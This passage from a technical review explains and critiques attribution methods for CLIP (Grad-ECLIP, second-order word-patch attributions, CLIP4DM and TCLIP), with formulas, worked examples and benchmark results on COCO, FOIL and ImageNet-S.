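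Grad-ECLIP's second map gives each word in a caption a heat value. On one web image, the words that mattered most were "cowboy", "horses" and "desert", in that order. On a chest X-ray, OpenAI's CLIP relied on "defined" and "lobe" and highlighted the entire lobe, while a version fine-tuned on X-rays relied on "defined opacities largely" and highlighted the abnormal area. Zhao and colleagues conclude that CLIP can separate and combine concepts, that it identifies some attributes better than others, and that its use of a word is related to how concrete the word is.

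### Why two separate maps can't pair words with regions

A caption map and an image map don't show which word goes with which region. Suppose a caption contains "dog" and "frisbee", and the image has one region for each. Here are two ways in which the pairs could contribute to the score:

| | Model 1: dog region | Model 1: frisbee region | Model 2: dog region | Model 2: frisbee region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
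| "dog" | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| "frisbee" | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Model 1 matches the words to the correct regions, and model 2 swaps them. Adding up the pairs gives every word and every region a total of 0.2 in both models, so the separate word and region maps are identical. A new map for "dog" alone would help, but CLIP would then be scoring a different text.

Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, compute a value for every pair. Their method compares the image with a black one and the caption with a sequence of padding tokens. Let $g$ be the image encoder, $a$ the features of the image and $r$ those of the black image. Each patch $i$ gets a vector in the space shared with text:

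$$\phi_i = \sum_{c \,\in\, \text{patch } i} (a_c - r_c)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g\big(r + \alpha(a - r)\big)}{\partial a_c}\, d\alpha$$

A single gradient is only accurate for small changes. The integral averages the gradients along a straight path from the black image to the real one, so the vectors for all the patches add up exactly to the change in the encoder's output. In practice, the method approximates the integral with 50 steps and usually starts from the second-last hidden layer. The same calculation for the text encoder gives each word $j$ a vector $\psi_j$, and the value for a pair is

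$$A_{ij} = \phi_i \cdot \psi_j$$

This works because CLIP's encoders don't interact until the final dot product. For example, suppose the dog and frisbee patches have vectors (0.5, 0.1) and (−0.1, 0.4), and the words "dog" and "frisbee" have vectors (0.6, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.6).

| | Dog patch | Frisbee patch |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.29 | −0.10 |
| "frisbee" | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The four values add up to 0.45, which is the dot product of the summed patch vectors (0.4, 0.5) and the summed word vectors (0.5, 0.5).

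If $f$ is the score and $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the blank image and blank caption, the sum of all pairs equals

$$f(a,b) - f(r_a,b) - f(a,r_b) + f(r_a,r_b)$$

Moeller and colleagues treat the last three terms as close to zero, so that the values for the pairs add up to the score itself. This is doubtful for CLIP, because mismatched images and texts can score well above zero. In Cui and Fan's two examples, they scored about half as high as the matched ones. It is safer to read the values as parts of a difference from blank inputs.

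### How well the pairs predict the score

The main tests used COCO captions and OpenAI's ViT-B/16. One test removed or restored patches in order of their values and tracked the similarity score. Another compared the map for an object named in the caption with the object's bounding box.

| Method | Removing patches (lower is better) | Restoring patches (higher is better) | Hottest patch in box (%) | Median heat in box (%) |
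|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order attribution | 16.33 | 24.43 | 79.0 | 72.3 |
| Interaction-CAM | 21.04 | 20.47 | 54.6 | 38.6 |
| InteractionLIME | 20.25 | 20.58 | 34.9 | 27.9 |
| Products of final word and patch vectors | 23.97 | 16.24 | 21.4 | 18.1 |
| Random order | 20.47 | 20.47 | – | – |

Interaction-CAM is the same method with a single gradient instead of the integral and with zeros as the reference. It does no better than a random order in the first two tests, so averaging the gradients seems important. InteractionLIME fits a simpler model to CLIP's scores on altered inputs. It nearly matches the new method at ranking words, but not at ranking patches. Multiplying the final word and patch vectors does worse than chance, which is consistent with how CLIP's patch outputs tend to match the background.

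The maps also separate objects within one caption. In COCO images with two different objects, the value between a word and the object it names was positive in 97.1 percent of cases, while the value between the word and the other object was negative in 65.6 percent. Moeller and colleagues take this to mean that CLIP penalizes mismatches.

A simpler cause could be the normalization in the cosine. If a dog alone gives the image vector (1, 0), its cosine with "dog" is 1. Adding a frisbee that contributes (0, 1) turns the image vector by 45 degrees and lowers the cosine to 0.71. The frisbee then gets a negative value for "dog", although its own vector is orthogonal to the word's. A negative value can therefore arise without CLIP having detected a conflict between the object and the word.

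Changing the caption is a more direct test. The researchers replaced one object in each caption with a plausible but wrong one. On a small hand-made COCO set, the score fell in 95.2 percent of cases, and the value for the object's box fell equally often. On automatically generated captions, the score fell in 89.1 percent of cases and the box's value in 74.1 percent.

The worst maps, with less than a fifth of their heat in the box, fell into five groups:

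- scenes whose objects often occur together, such as bathrooms or baseball fields
- heat that spills over the edge of the box
- objects that are partly hidden
- objects that CLIP mistook for something else
- unusual scenes

The first group made up about half of the failures in all three models. One would expect this from CLIP's training, since a caption for a tennis match rarely requires the model to distinguish the racket from the court.

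Results also varied between objects. With an OpenCLIP model, an average of 92 percent of the heat for "sheep" fell in the box, but only 7 percent for "snowboard". Size probably explains part of this, because a large box would contain more of the heat even if it were spread evenly. Fine-tuning on COCO captions raised the share of hottest patches that fell in the box from 63.3 to 83.2 percent, which size can't explain. The fine-tuning used no boxes, so captions alone were enough to improve the match between words and regions.

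### Finding the word that doesn't fit

Most heat maps discard negative values. Nam, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP*, keep them to find words in a caption that don't fit the image. Their method, CLIP4DM, changes CheferCAM in two ways. It leaves out the step that sets negative products to zero, and it averages the layers instead of multiplying them, since the product of two negative values would be positive. In the text encoder, the relevance matrix is

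$$R = \frac{1}{L - \tilde{l} + 1}\sum_{l=\tilde{l}}^{L}\;\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \nabla A_l^{(h)} \odot A_l^{(h)}$$

where the sum covers the last three layers. The row for the end-of-text marker gives each token a value, and a word is flagged if the average over its tokens falls below a threshold just under zero.

FOIL is a set of COCO captions in which one object has been replaced with a similar one. CLIP4DM correctly identified the substituted word in 73.2 percent of them with ViT-B/32 and in 83.6 percent with the larger ViT-H/14. On nocaps-FOIL, which covers more kinds of object, the same two models gave 60.3 and 71.6 percent. ALOHa, a slower system that combines several models and uses reference captions, identified 40.0 percent on FOIL and 45.2 percent on nocaps-FOIL.

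These tests required the method to pick one word. On prompts written by users of image generators, it also had to decide how many words to flag. With ViT-H/14, it found 51.6 percent of the words that people had marked as wrong, but only 36.5 percent of the words it flagged were ones people had marked. A stricter threshold raised the share of flagged words that people had marked to 48.7 percent, but the method then found only 23.1 percent of the marked words.

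The method was best at nouns, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.393. It scored 0.301 on verbs, 0.258 on adjectives and only 0.132 on numbers. Nam and colleagues connect these results with other evidence that CLIP is weak at counting and attributes.

An ablation on nocaps-FOIL compares CLIP4DM with a method that removes each word in turn and picks the one whose removal raises the score most. The removal method correctly identified the wrong word in 56.6 percent of cases, compared with 71.6 percent for CLIP4DM. (The paper describes the removal method as better, but its table shows the opposite.) Removing a word directly measures its effect on the score, so CLIP4DM's higher detection rate doesn't necessarily mean it explains the score more faithfully. A correct word can lower the score if it is unusual in captions, and a wrong one can raise it if it resembles what is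 in the picture.

The signs of these gradients, like those of other attention gradients, are also partly arbitrary. Adding the same vector to all the value vectors in a head and subtracting it after the weighted sum leaves CLIP's output unchanged but can turn a positive gradient negative. This only changes some colors in a heat map, but it can change which words CLIP4DM counts as wrong. The support for CLIP4DM therefore comes from its benchmark results, not from any inherent meaning of zero.

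### Word maps without gradients

In *What does CLIP see per token?*, Khan and Lee (2026) use a much simpler method called TCLIP. It projects the final vector of every word and every patch into the shared space and computes the cosine for each word-patch pair. It then averages the maps from 25 shifted copies of the image and lowers values that fall below an automatically chosen threshold.

TCLIP maps the similarity between image patches and single words. CLIP's score uses neither the patch vectors nor the word vectors, although the paper describes TCLIP as decomposing that score.

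On COCO with ViT-B/32, 19.07 percent of the boxes drawn from TCLIP's maps were correct, compared with 12.82 percent for CheferCAM and 12.73 percent for gScoreCAM. On ImageNet-S, the hottest point of TCLIP's map lay on the object in 77.5 percent of images. Zhao and colleagues reported a higher figure for Grad-ECLIP, 89.0 percent with ViT-B/16, but Khan and Lee leave Grad-ECLIP out of their table for this test and call TCLIP's result the best so far. TCLIP's maps overlap better with the object's outline, at 38.2 percent compared with 28.7 percent for Grad-ECLIP.

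It is unclear why TCLIP works this well. Other researchers found that ViT-B/32's patch outputs match the background better than the object, and Moeller and colleagues got very poor maps from nearly the same calculation on ViT-B/16. Averaging shifted copies and lowering the lowest values shouldn't make a map that highlights the background highlight the object instead. TCLIP may work because it skips the normalization that CLIP applies before the projection, which its formula doesn't show, but the paper has no ablation that tests this.

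The measurements use class names, most of them single words, so they also don't test the central claim that the maps separate the words of a longer text. The evidence for captions consists of examples, such as separate maps for the woman, the dog and the cat in "a woman with her dog and cat", or a map for "minimalist" that highlights empty space. The COCO test by Moeller and colleagues would be a suitable check. It takes an object's name within a full caption and compares the map for that name with the object's box.
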